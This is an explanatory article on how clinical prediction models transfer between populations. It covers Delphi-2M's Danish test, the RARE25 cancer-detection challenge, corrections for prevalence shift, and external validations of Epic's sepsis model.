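The UK Biobank, a research study, recruited about 500,000 people aged 37 to 73 between 2006 and 2010. Its participants are more often white, and on average richer and better educated, than the British public. They also tend to be healthier, as volunteers for medical studies often are. Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 participants, using records up to the end of June 2020, and kept another 100,639 for validation.

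The participants' histories combine questionnaires, general practitioner (GP) records, hospital admissions, and the cancer and death registers. Questionnaires and GP records mostly list common conditions, while hospital records include more of the dangerous ones, such as heart attacks and septicaemia. Some participants lack one or more of these sources for part of their lives, so a person without GP records can appear free of conditions that only a GP would have recorded.

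### Accuracy across diseases

Among the validation participants, Delphi-2M predicted the next diagnosis with an average AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers compared people of the same sex within five-year age bands, so older people's higher rates of illness did little to raise this score. The AUROC was above 0.5 for 97% of diagnoses.

The model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.97, probably because many deaths closely follow a grave diagnosis. In one participant, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. Predicted rates of septicaemia also varied widely between people of the same age and sex, which indicates that earlier diagnoses help predict it. For asthma and arthrosis (joint wear), the predictions stayed close to the average for the person's age and sex.

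The model performed about as well as the risk scores that doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. Diagnosis codes contain no blood sugar readings, so adding codes from more patients would not provide that information.

An AUROC of 0.76 describes how well a model ranks people by risk, not how often its forecasts come true. Shmatko and colleagues simulated the later lives of about 63,600 validation participants from the age of 60. In the first year, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. Twenty years later, less than 14% of the model's diagnoses were correct.

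The statistician Mark van de Wiel calls the next-event result "pretty useless" in *From Data to Diagnosis*, a post on the blog of VVSOR, the Dutch statistical society. He argues that healthy people need to know when an event will happen, since everyone has one eventually. The next diagnosis also often comes within weeks, during the same illness. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the average AUROC falls to 0.70 when they leave ten years between the last available record and the diagnosis. Van de Wiel found it unclear whether this ten-year test counted people who had become ill earlier. The methods section indicates that it did not, because the model used only records from at least ten years before the first diagnosis.

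More training data improved Delphi-2M overall, but a larger American study is more informative about rare diseases. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims to train three kinds of model to predict 1,208 diseases. The first used Delphi's design and was trained from scratch on the claims. The second, ReClaim, is their own transformer, which also uses data on procedures, drugs and costs. The third, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and needs a separate model for each disease.

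The study classed 437 of the diseases as rare, affecting no more than 5 in 10,000 people. ReClaim's average AUROC was 0.17 higher than LightGBM's for these diseases and about 0.05 higher for the rest. Its lead over Delphi's design was 0.07 for rare diseases and about 0.06 for the rest. Rarity therefore harmed LightGBM's separate models much more than the joint transformers, perhaps because a joint model can apply what it learns from common diseases to related rare ones. However, the comparison favours the transformers, because they learned from 118 million people and LightGBM from 5 million.

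ReClaim's average was slightly higher for rare diseases (0.765) than for common ones (0.746), though results for rare diseases varied more. But its dataset is so large that even rare diseases can have many cases. A disease that affects 5 in 10,000 people would provide about 59,000 cases in the claims data and about 200 in Delphi-2M's British training data, so ReClaim's results do not show that 200 cases are enough.

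### Traces of recruitment and record-keeping

Only living people could join the UK Biobank, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M's death rates with national statistics and found the same gap in the model's estimates. The data also understate rates of diseases that often kill, such as fatal cancers in middle age, because someone who died of cancer at 50 could not volunteer at 60.

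Recruitment could also have produced a false risk factor. Participants reported their smoking and drinking when they joined, and their deaths could appear in the data only after that point. A model could therefore have learned that having a smoking status on file raises the risk of death. To break this link, the researchers randomly shifted the ages attached to smoking, drinking and body mass index by up to 20 years backwards or 40 years forwards. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of these factors.

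The sources of the records had a larger effect on the model's predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history included other hospital records. Hospitals supplied 93% of septicaemia cases, and the predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data. The model can infer the source of a diagnosis from the disease, even though it receives no label for the source.

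Some of this difference may be real, because people ill enough to enter hospital are more likely to develop septicaemia. Some may also arise because the data cannot show septicaemia in people without linked hospital records, however ill they become. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that at least some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete records. Such an artefact would be less useful for prediction in a country where every history comes from hospitals, and the Danish data came from the national hospital and death registers.

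### The Danish test

The Danish test covered everyone living in the country who was aged 50 to 80 on 1 January 2016. Delphi-2M received their diagnoses from 1978 up to that date. The researchers skipped 2016 and compared the predictions with new diagnoses in 2017, for 796 diseases with at least 25 cases each. They ran the same kind of test in Britain.

| | Britain | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 471,057 volunteers | 1.93 million residents |
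| Source of diagnoses | Questionnaires, GPs, hospitals, cancer and death registers | Hospital and death registers |
| Smoking, drinking and body mass index | Available | Missing |
| Last records given to the model | June 2020 | December 2015 |
| New diagnoses tested | July 2021 to June 2022 | 2017 |
| Average AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation across diseases | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The loss of 0.02 is small, and some of it may come from the missing information on smoking, drinking and weight. The British score may also be a little high because most people in the British test had supplied earlier records for training. On the other hand, the researchers made the Danish data more like the British data by removing disease codes absent from the UK Biobank.

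The right British AUROC for comparison is 0.69. The better-known 0.76 comes from predicting the next event, which is easier. Changing the task within Britain lowered the AUROC by 0.07, more than three times as much as changing the country.

The article's main text does not say which disease groups lost the most accuracy in Denmark, but it reports a correlation of 0.76 between the British and Danish AUROCs of individual diseases. Together with the standard deviations in the table, this implies that the change in AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across diseases. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one disease in six lost more than 0.08, and over a third scored higher in Denmark. Chance explains part of this variation, since the AUROC for a disease with only 25 Danish cases has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

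All these results concern ranking. Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the observed rates among British validation participants, but the main text gives no calibration result for Denmark. The model's rates could be too low for a whole population, because it learned from healthy volunteers. They could be too high for conditions that GPs usually treat, because the Danish hospital register misses many of those cases. If half of new high blood pressure diagnoses never reached the register, a correct British rate would be twice the recorded Danish one.

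Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that it could help to select people for screening. A programme that invites the 5% of people at highest risk needs only a correct ranking. They also propose forecasting how much disease a region will have, which requires accurate rates. Van de Wiel expects insurers and health planners to benefit most, because uncertainty about individuals averages out in a large population, but he adds that biases from the training data do not. The Danish result therefore offers more support for screening than for planning.

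Simulated futures need the same check. *Healthcare hasn't reached its 'MedGPT moment'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a warning from Stanford researchers. If 60 of a patient's 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the estimated risk is 60%, but the share of similar patients who actually return may be quite different. Delphi-2M's simulations did reproduce disease rates at ages 70 to 75 among the British validation participants, who came from the same study as the training data.

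### How different the two countries are

Shmatko and colleagues conclude that such models are "largely applicable across national healthcare systems" without further training. Britain and Denmark are a favourable pair for this claim. Both countries fund most care through taxes, usually require a GP's referral to see a hospital specialist, and use ICD-10, so a similar chain of decisions leads from an illness to a code. Most people in both countries are also white northern Europeans. The largest difference was that the Danish data lacked GP records, but the model still kept most of its ability to rank patients.

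The Danish results are good evidence that Delphi-2M learned more than patterns specific to the UK Biobank. They are only weak evidence about how the model would perform in countries where patients go straight to specialists, or where hospitals earn more by recording more diagnoses, because both arrangements change who receives a diagnosis code and when.

### The same design in American records

Two American groups have since trained models with Delphi's design on US records. Their studies test whether the method works in another health system, but not how the parameters learned from British data would perform there.

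Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, trained a model on the records of 1.69 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a network of 11 hospitals and more than 200 outpatient clinics. Its median AUROC for the next diagnosis was 0.871, well above Delphi-2M's average in Britain, but it fell faster as predictions reached further ahead, to 0.767 at one year and 0.706 at three. Delphi-2M's fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

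The way hospitals record illness probably explains both differences. A patient under investigation receives several related codes within a few weeks, and the typical gap before the next diagnosis was 42 days. Over longer periods, patients also receive care outside the network, which its records miss. Adding repeat diagnoses to the histories lowered the next-event AUROC by 0.014. About half of these repeats came within 30 days of the previous entry for the same disease.

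Zhu and colleagues also gave the model records up to the end of 2022 and tested it on first diagnoses in 2024. The median AUROC across 898 diseases was 0.713, and for 80% of them the model beat a baseline that used only age and sex. The benefit varied between groups.

| Outcome in 2024 | Model's average AUROC | Age and sex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 0.747 | 0.631 |
| Infectious diseases | 0.731 | 0.642 |
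| Metabolic diseases | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.720 | 0.655 |
| Tumours | 0.657 | 0.641 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Death | 0.693 | 0.716 |

Medical history added little to the prediction of tumours, and the model did worse than age and sex alone at predicting death and pregnancy. The baseline figures also show how much of an AUROC near 0.7 can come from age and sex alone.

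The retrained model's predicted rates were close to the observed rates for diseases ranging from very rare to very common. This is encouraging, but the plot's scale covers several powers of ten, so a disease that occurred at twice its predicted rate would still lie close to the line where the two rates are equal.

The two studies' totals suggest that rates could transfer badly without retraining. The Danish data contain about 0.5 new diagnoses per person in 2017, and the Mass General Brigham data about 1.7 per patient in 2024. The age ranges and disease lists differ somewhat, and the American group includes only patients rather than all residents. Even so, a model that predicted the correct total for Denmark would predict less than a third as many diagnoses per person as Mass General Brigham recorded.

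Ma and colleagues tested how well models trained on insurance claims work on hospital records. They applied their finished models to 5,845 patients from Stanford and 113,590 from Yale's health system. The number of diseases they could test differed slightly between datasets.

| Test data | Diseases | Delphi's design | ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 1,208 | 0.694 | 0.756 |
| Stanford | 1,024 | 0.690 | 0.726 |
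| Yale | 1,149 | 0.677 | 0.697 |

ReClaim scored highest everywhere, but its lead over Delphi's design shrank from 0.062 in the claims data to 0.020 at Yale. One likely reason is that ReClaim had learned to use the cost of care, which the hospital records do not contain. Delphi's design uses little besides diagnoses, age and sex, so the move to hospital records removed less of its input. The passage of time hurt its performance more than the change of data source did. When Ma and colleagues tested it on claims from 2023 onwards, using only earlier records as input, its AUROC fell to 0.630.

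Across 1,013 diseases found in all three datasets, prevalence averaged 2.95 times the claims-data level at Stanford and 1.49 times at Yale. Yet both models' AUROC fell less at Stanford than at Yale. Ma and colleagues compared the disease predictions by AUROC alone, so risk estimates could have been three times too low at Stanford without lowering the reported scores.

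## A cancer detector tested at the true rate of disease

Developers often train cancer detectors on images in which cancer is far more common than in the clinic, because they need enough positive examples. The RARE25 challenge, an open competition held in 2025, tested such detectors at roughly the clinical rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the winning model gave about 28 false alerts for each correct one.

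The competition concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that arises with long-standing acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors inspect patients' lining at intervals with an endoscope, a camera on a flexible tube. Well under 1% of these patients develop cancer in a given year. Doctors can usually treat an early growth through the endoscope, but it may be faint, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. Entrants had to recognise images showing neoplasia, meaning early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it.

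### The images and the scoring rule

The organisers released training images from two Dutch hospitals and kept the validation and test images private. The private images came from twelve hospitals. All the images came from the same type of endoscope.

| Image set | Without neoplasia | With neoplasia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Validation | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
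| Complete test set | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |
| Test set as resampled for scoring | 23,176 | about 232 | 1.0% |

Neoplasia is much more common in the complete test set than in the clinic. To imitate the clinical rate, the organisers scored each entry 1,000 times and took the median as its final score. Each time, they used every image without neoplasia and a random sample of the images with it, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The resulting 1% neoplasia rate is per image, not per patient.

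The organisers ranked the entries by positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity. They set each model's alert threshold so that the model detected 90% of the images with neoplasia, then measured the share of its alerts that were correct.

Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final entry. The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a positive predictive value of 3.5%. At that setting, 10,000 images would produce about 2,570 alerts, 90 of them correct. The same model scored 32.0% on the complete test set.

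### How prevalence affects the share of correct alerts

Suppose a model with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp examines N patients, and a share π of them are ill. It raises Se × π × N correct alerts and (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × N false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives the positive predictive value:

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

For 1,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formula gives these results:

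| Prevalence | Ill | Correct alerts | Well | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 800 | 80 | 69% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 990 | 99 | 8% |

Dividing the correct alerts by the false ones gives a simpler version:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [Se / (1 − Sp)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which describes the model. The second is the odds of disease, which describe the patients.

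In the complete RARE25 test set, the odds of neoplasia are 3,232 to 23,176, or 0.139. The winner's positive predictive value of 32.0% corresponds to odds of 0.471, so its likelihood ratio was about 3.4. At odds of 1 to 100, the formula predicts a positive predictive value of 3.3%, close to the reported 3.5%. The lower prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the drop from 32.0% to 3.5%.

A likelihood ratio of 3.4 at 90% sensitivity means that about 27% of the images without neoplasia triggered a false alert. If there were 100 images without neoplasia for every image with it, the false alert rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct.

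The formula can also show that prevalence does not explain part of a drop. One South Korean team measured a positive predictive value of 25% on training images it had held back for testing. Moving from the training prevalence of 5.1% to 1% would reduce this to 5.8%, but every team scored below 4% in the final test. The 25% was probably too high, because the team had used the same measure to decide when to stop training, and each held-back group contained only about 32 images with neoplasia.

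The new images were probably harder too. A University of Tokyo team had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-back training images but 0.771 on a separate development set. A change in prevalence alone would have left the AUROC about the same. The organisers also note that removing patient details left compression artefacts on some training images, which the test images lack.

### What separated the best entries from the rest

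The German team averaged the predictions of 40 models. Half were first trained on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images, and the other half were versions of a general-purpose image model that the team adapted to the task. To find out which image changes would matter at a new hospital, the team trained on images from one hospital and tested on images from the other. It then made similar changes to the training images, such as altering colour and adding blur. It also trained half of the models to optimise a close substitute for the competition's score.

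The Tokyo team came second with a single model pretrained on everyday photographs. The team had also tried pretraining on endoscopy images, but the results were worse. The winning German team's median score was 17% higher than Tokyo's, and it ranked first in 60% of the resampled tests, compared with 30% for Tokyo. The entries differed in many ways, so the competition is weak evidence about which choices mattered most.

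Differences further down the ranking were larger. On the complete test set, the winner's positive predictive value was 52% higher than the fifth-placed team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth-placed team's. These figures imply values of about 21% for fifth place and 14% for tenth. Random alerts would have given 12.2%, so the tenth-placed model was barely better than chance at this sensitivity.

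The weaker models can still be useful. In the examples that Jaspers and colleagues show, every team's model detected the obvious growths, and the models differed mainly on the faint ones. A model must find many faint growths to reach 90% sensitivity. Tokyo's model had an AUPRC of 0.532 at 1% prevalence, where guessing would get 0.01, so it gave its highest scores mostly to images with neoplasia. A clinic that accepted a lower sensitivity would have far fewer false alerts, though the growths the model missed would tend to be the faint ones that doctors also overlook.

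The winning team also recalibrated its combined scores for a prevalence of 1%, and only one other team recalibrated after training. Recalibration cannot have helped the team win, because it changes the scores without changing their order, and all three of the competition's measures depend only on the order. A doctor would still need the recalibrated scores to know a patient's actual risk.

### Correcting one patient's risk

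The correction for prevalence shift follows from Bayes' rule. It assumes that ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and that well patients do too. For a patient with findings x, let L(x) be how common those findings are among ill patients, divided by how common they are among well ones. If p is the patient's risk and π is the prevalence, with s for the source hospital and t for the target, then

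pₛ / (1 − pₛ) = L(x) × πₛ / (1 − πₛ)

pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = L(x) × πₜ / (1 − πₜ)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L(x). Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for the log-odds log[p / (1 − p)], gives

logit(pₜ) = logit(pₛ) + logit(πₜ) − logit(πₛ)

Suppose a model trained at a hospital with 20% prevalence estimates a patient's risk at 60%, and the prevalence at the target hospital is 1%. The patient's log-odds at the source are 0.41, and the log-odds of the two prevalences are −1.39 and −4.60. The corrected log-odds are therefore 0.41 − 4.60 + 1.39 = −2.80, which is a risk of about 6%. The patient's findings are six times as common in ill patients as in well ones, which is enough to raise a risk of 20% to 60%, but raises a risk of 1% only to about 6%.

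*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives a more general version for a model that chooses among several diseases. This version multiplies each disease's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The assumption suits some tasks better than others. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between diagnosis, where an existing disease produces the findings, and forecasting, where the findings come before the outcome. A growth in the oesophagus looks much the same however many other patients have one. But if a target hospital has fewer heart attacks only because its patients are younger, a model that already uses age may be correct without adjustment, and the formula would lower its predictions a second time.

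### AUROC and the choice of alert threshold

The correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, so the patients' ranking doesn't change. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it stays the same after the correction, just as it does when prevalence changes.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested models for 30 medical image tasks on balanced data, then on data in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. AUROC was unaffected, but calibration generally worsened as the imbalance grew.

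The alert threshold should depend on the costs of the two possible errors. Let M be the cost of missing an ill patient and F the cost of a false alert. For a patient with risk p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. An alert is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alert, the threshold is a risk of 5%. This threshold does not depend on prevalence, so it stays at 5% as long as the risks are correct for the target hospital. On the example model's uncorrected scores, the equivalent threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.57. The patient with a score of 0.60 is just above it and still triggers an alert. If the hospital kept the threshold at 0.05 on uncorrected scores, it would receive alerts for patients whose actual risk was as low as 0.2%.

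Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not suit data with a different prevalence. They recommend judging models by expected cost, which for one disease is

π × (1 − Se) × M + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × F

with the target hospital's prevalence as π. Their recalibration method divides a model's raw outputs by one number, to correct over- or underconfidence, and adds an adjustment for each class, to account for prevalence. It reduced the expected cost by an average of 25% when all errors cost the same. Division alone was not enough. Developers seem to neglect this step: of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

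RARE25 fixed the sensitivity at 90%, and its score did not account for the relative harm of missed growths and false alerts. At that setting, the winning model's alerts would be worth having only if a missed growth were at least 28 times as harmful as a false alert. That is plausible, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alert may require only a second look. But frequent false alerts also prolong the procedure and reduce doctors' trust in the system, so each one may do more harm as their number rises.

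### Estimating prevalence at the target hospital

The correction requires the prevalence of the disease at the target hospital, which existing records may not provide reliably. The most direct way to measure it is a labelled pilot, in which doctors diagnose a sample of patients and count how many have the disease. The sample must represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and the diagnoses must be correct.

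A pilot has to be large when the disease is rare. Among 1,000 patients at 1% prevalence, doctors would expect to find ten cases. The 95% interval for the prevalence would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected risk of the patient in the example could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, a range that includes the 5% alert threshold.

A hospital can also use the pilot for intercept recalibration, which finds the constant b that makes the average corrected risk equal to the observed share of ill patients:

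average of σ(logit(pᵢ) + b) = share of pilot patients who are ill

Here pᵢ is the model's risk for pilot patient i, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. If the model was calibrated at its source and only the prevalence has changed, b should match the difference in the log-odds formula, apart from sampling error. If the model also generally overestimates or underestimates risk, b corrects for that too. The method assumes that one constant suits every patient. A hospital with more labelled patients could consider retraining, which researchers have compared with recalibration for US intensive-care models abroad.

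Two other methods need no diagnoses from the target hospital. One uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model's outputs match the true diagnoses, which developers can compile at the source hospital. For one disease, the table supplies the sensitivity and specificity. If a share q of the target patients trigger an alert, then q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π), and solving for the prevalence gives

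π = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an alert rate of 10.8% implies a prevalence of 1%. The method assumes that both are the same at the target hospital, and for a rare disease, small differences in specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity there were 89%, the alert rate would be 11.8% and the estimated prevalence 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If it were 91%, the estimate would be below zero. Real differences can be much larger, as with sepsis alerts in US hospitals.

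Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the target prevalence from the risk estimates. It starts with the source prevalence, then repeatedly corrects every target patient's risk using the current prevalence estimate and takes the average corrected risk as the next estimate.

With the same model and a source prevalence of 20%, the initial estimated risk is 69% for patients with an alert and 2.7% for the others. At the target hospital, where 10.8% of patients trigger an alert, the average estimated risk is 9.9%. Correcting the risks for a prevalence of 9.9% lowers the average to 6.4%, and the next round lowers it to 4.8%. With further rounds, the estimated prevalence settles at 1%.

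EM also assumes that ill patients look the same at both hospitals, that well patients do too, and that the model's predicted risks were calibrated at the source hospital.

### Corrections based on miscalibrated models

Zhang and colleagues compared the two label-free methods on everyday photographs in ten categories, varying how common each category was. The table gives the mean squared error (×1,000) of the estimated changes under the strongest shift. Vector scaling recalibrates a model by rescaling and shifting each category's score separately.

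| Model's outputs | Confusion matrix | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 5.27 | 14.06 |
| After vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 |

EM did much worse than the confusion matrix method when the model was uncalibrated but much better after recalibration. A hospital that knows only a model's AUROC cannot tell which method to prefer.

EM can also make predictions worse than leaving them uncorrected. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested models that sort texts into categories, again changing only how common the categories were. One task was to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative. Neutral items made up 59.5% of the development data, but a commercial model called Jev gave that category an average probability of 41.0%.

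Under the simulated shifts, the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 without correction. Correcting with EM, starting from the true category frequencies, raised the gap to 0.172, because the method treated Jev's existing bias against the neutral category as evidence that neutral news had become rarer. When Iqbal and colleagues started EM from Jev's own average predictions instead, the gap fell to 0.089.

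Labelled data helped much more. On a hate speech task, label-free EM reduced Jev's calibration gap from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled examples and then applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Across the tasks, a moderate shift raised the error rate among the answers a model was confident enough to give by at most 2.3 percentage points on average, but one shift raised it by 35 points.

### Mismatched labels and missed cases

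EM can also fail when two hospitals use different diagnostic categories. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a model on patients labelled with six subtypes of breast cancer. The target patients' labels came from a five-subtype system that lacks claudin-low. EM still estimated that 7.5% of the target patients had that subtype.

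Some of those patients may have had claudin-low tumours, but their labels could only be other subtypes, so every claudin-low prediction counted as an error. Removing claudin-low from the model's options raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% in a group of 987 patients. Correcting for prevalence as well raised it only to 80.7%. The model's predictions did not reveal that claudin-low was missing from the labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers must take the list of possible labels from a dataset's documentation.

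The prevalence correction also improved the Brier score but lowered the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and was weighted equally across subtypes. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off under their strongest shift, where accuracy rose slightly but average sensitivity across the categories fell considerably. The correction lowers the probability of categories that have become rare, so a model that always picks the most probable category will miss more of the rare cases. Picking the most probable category is right if all errors are equally harmful, but missing a rare cancer is worse than a false alarm. A lower alert threshold can recover the missed cases.

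A threshold that limits the overall error rate can be dangerous for the same reason. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied models that predict death within 24 months in people with lung cancer. The target data contained 123 usable patients, 28 of whom died in that time. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers used 31 patients to fit an intercept correction, 31 to set a threshold and 61 for testing.

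The system released a patient without human review if it ruled out death. The researchers set its threshold so that it would rule out the true outcome for at most about 10% of all patients. Before the correction, a model based on clinical data sent everyone for review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, but it released 39% of the patients who later died. The overall error rate rose only from 8.3% to 9.0%. Because only 22.8% of the patients died, the system could be wrong about as many as 44% of the deaths and still stay within the 10% limit.

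A separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share of them released to 1.7%, but the system then sent 95.6% of all patients for review. Such a threshold needs at least nine deaths to be informative at the 10% level, but a group of 31 patients contained seven on average. With or without the intercept correction, a second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction was not the only source of danger.

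A single constant can also leave errors in particular groups of patients. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, an intensive-care severity score, in a public subset of eICU. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white ones, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost correct for white patients. The subset was too small to show whether the full database has the same pattern. If it does, a constant fitted to all patients would mostly reflect the white majority and leave much of the error for African American patients uncorrected.

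## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Patients without sepsis often differ between hospitals, which violates the prevalence correction's assumption that patients without the disease look the same at both hospitals. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's harmful reaction to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

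The best-known of these programs comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and drugs. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

### Epic's figures and the first outside tests

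Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, using data from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a 2021 summary from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

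Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

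The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. A later Michigan study tested this by counting only scores from before treatment began. According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patient encounters. The average AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, which is below Epic's range. Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation to real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one site.

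### One model in nine hospitals

Nine of the 11 sites come from a single study of networked hospitals, which ran from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the study's researchers.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8 | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2 | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5 | 0.60 |
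| F | 54,206 | 7.2 | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7 | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2 | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0 | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1 | 0.56 |

The model ranked patients most accurately at the two hospitals with the lowest sepsis rates and least accurately at the two with the highest. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC was −0.80.

Hospitals E and H do not fit the pattern. E has the third-highest sepsis rate but an AUROC of 0.70, while H has a lower rate and an AUROC of only 0.60. Chance cannot explain H's result, because its 95% interval is only 0.59 to 0.62. Without hospitals A and B, the correlation among the other seven shrinks to −0.21. The pattern therefore depends largely on A and B, which may be unusual in other ways.

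AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so something that accompanies a high sepsis rate must explain the model's worse performance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of cancer, multiple conditions and sepsis itself.

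### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can train it further on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

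*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. Michigan and Oregon each supplied patients from one large academic referral hospital, and Emory, in Atlanta, supplied patients from six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, is a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance.

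| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis (%) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department (%) | 39 | 44 | 72 | 60 |
| Median stay without sepsis (days) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
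| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarest, but lowest at Michigan, even though sepsis was most common at Oregon.

Wong and colleagues offer several explanations. Sepsis present on arrival is probably easier to detect than sepsis that develops on a ward. The referral hospitals also had more complex patients, who stayed longer. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable that early without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. If many of the excluded cases were obvious, the exclusion left Michigan with cases that were harder to detect.

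The same score meant different things at different sites, even after local tuning. To detect 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory could use 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold. Because the scores are not percentages of risk, a hospital has to check how they correspond to risk in its own patients before it can weigh the harms of missed cases and false alarms to choose a threshold.

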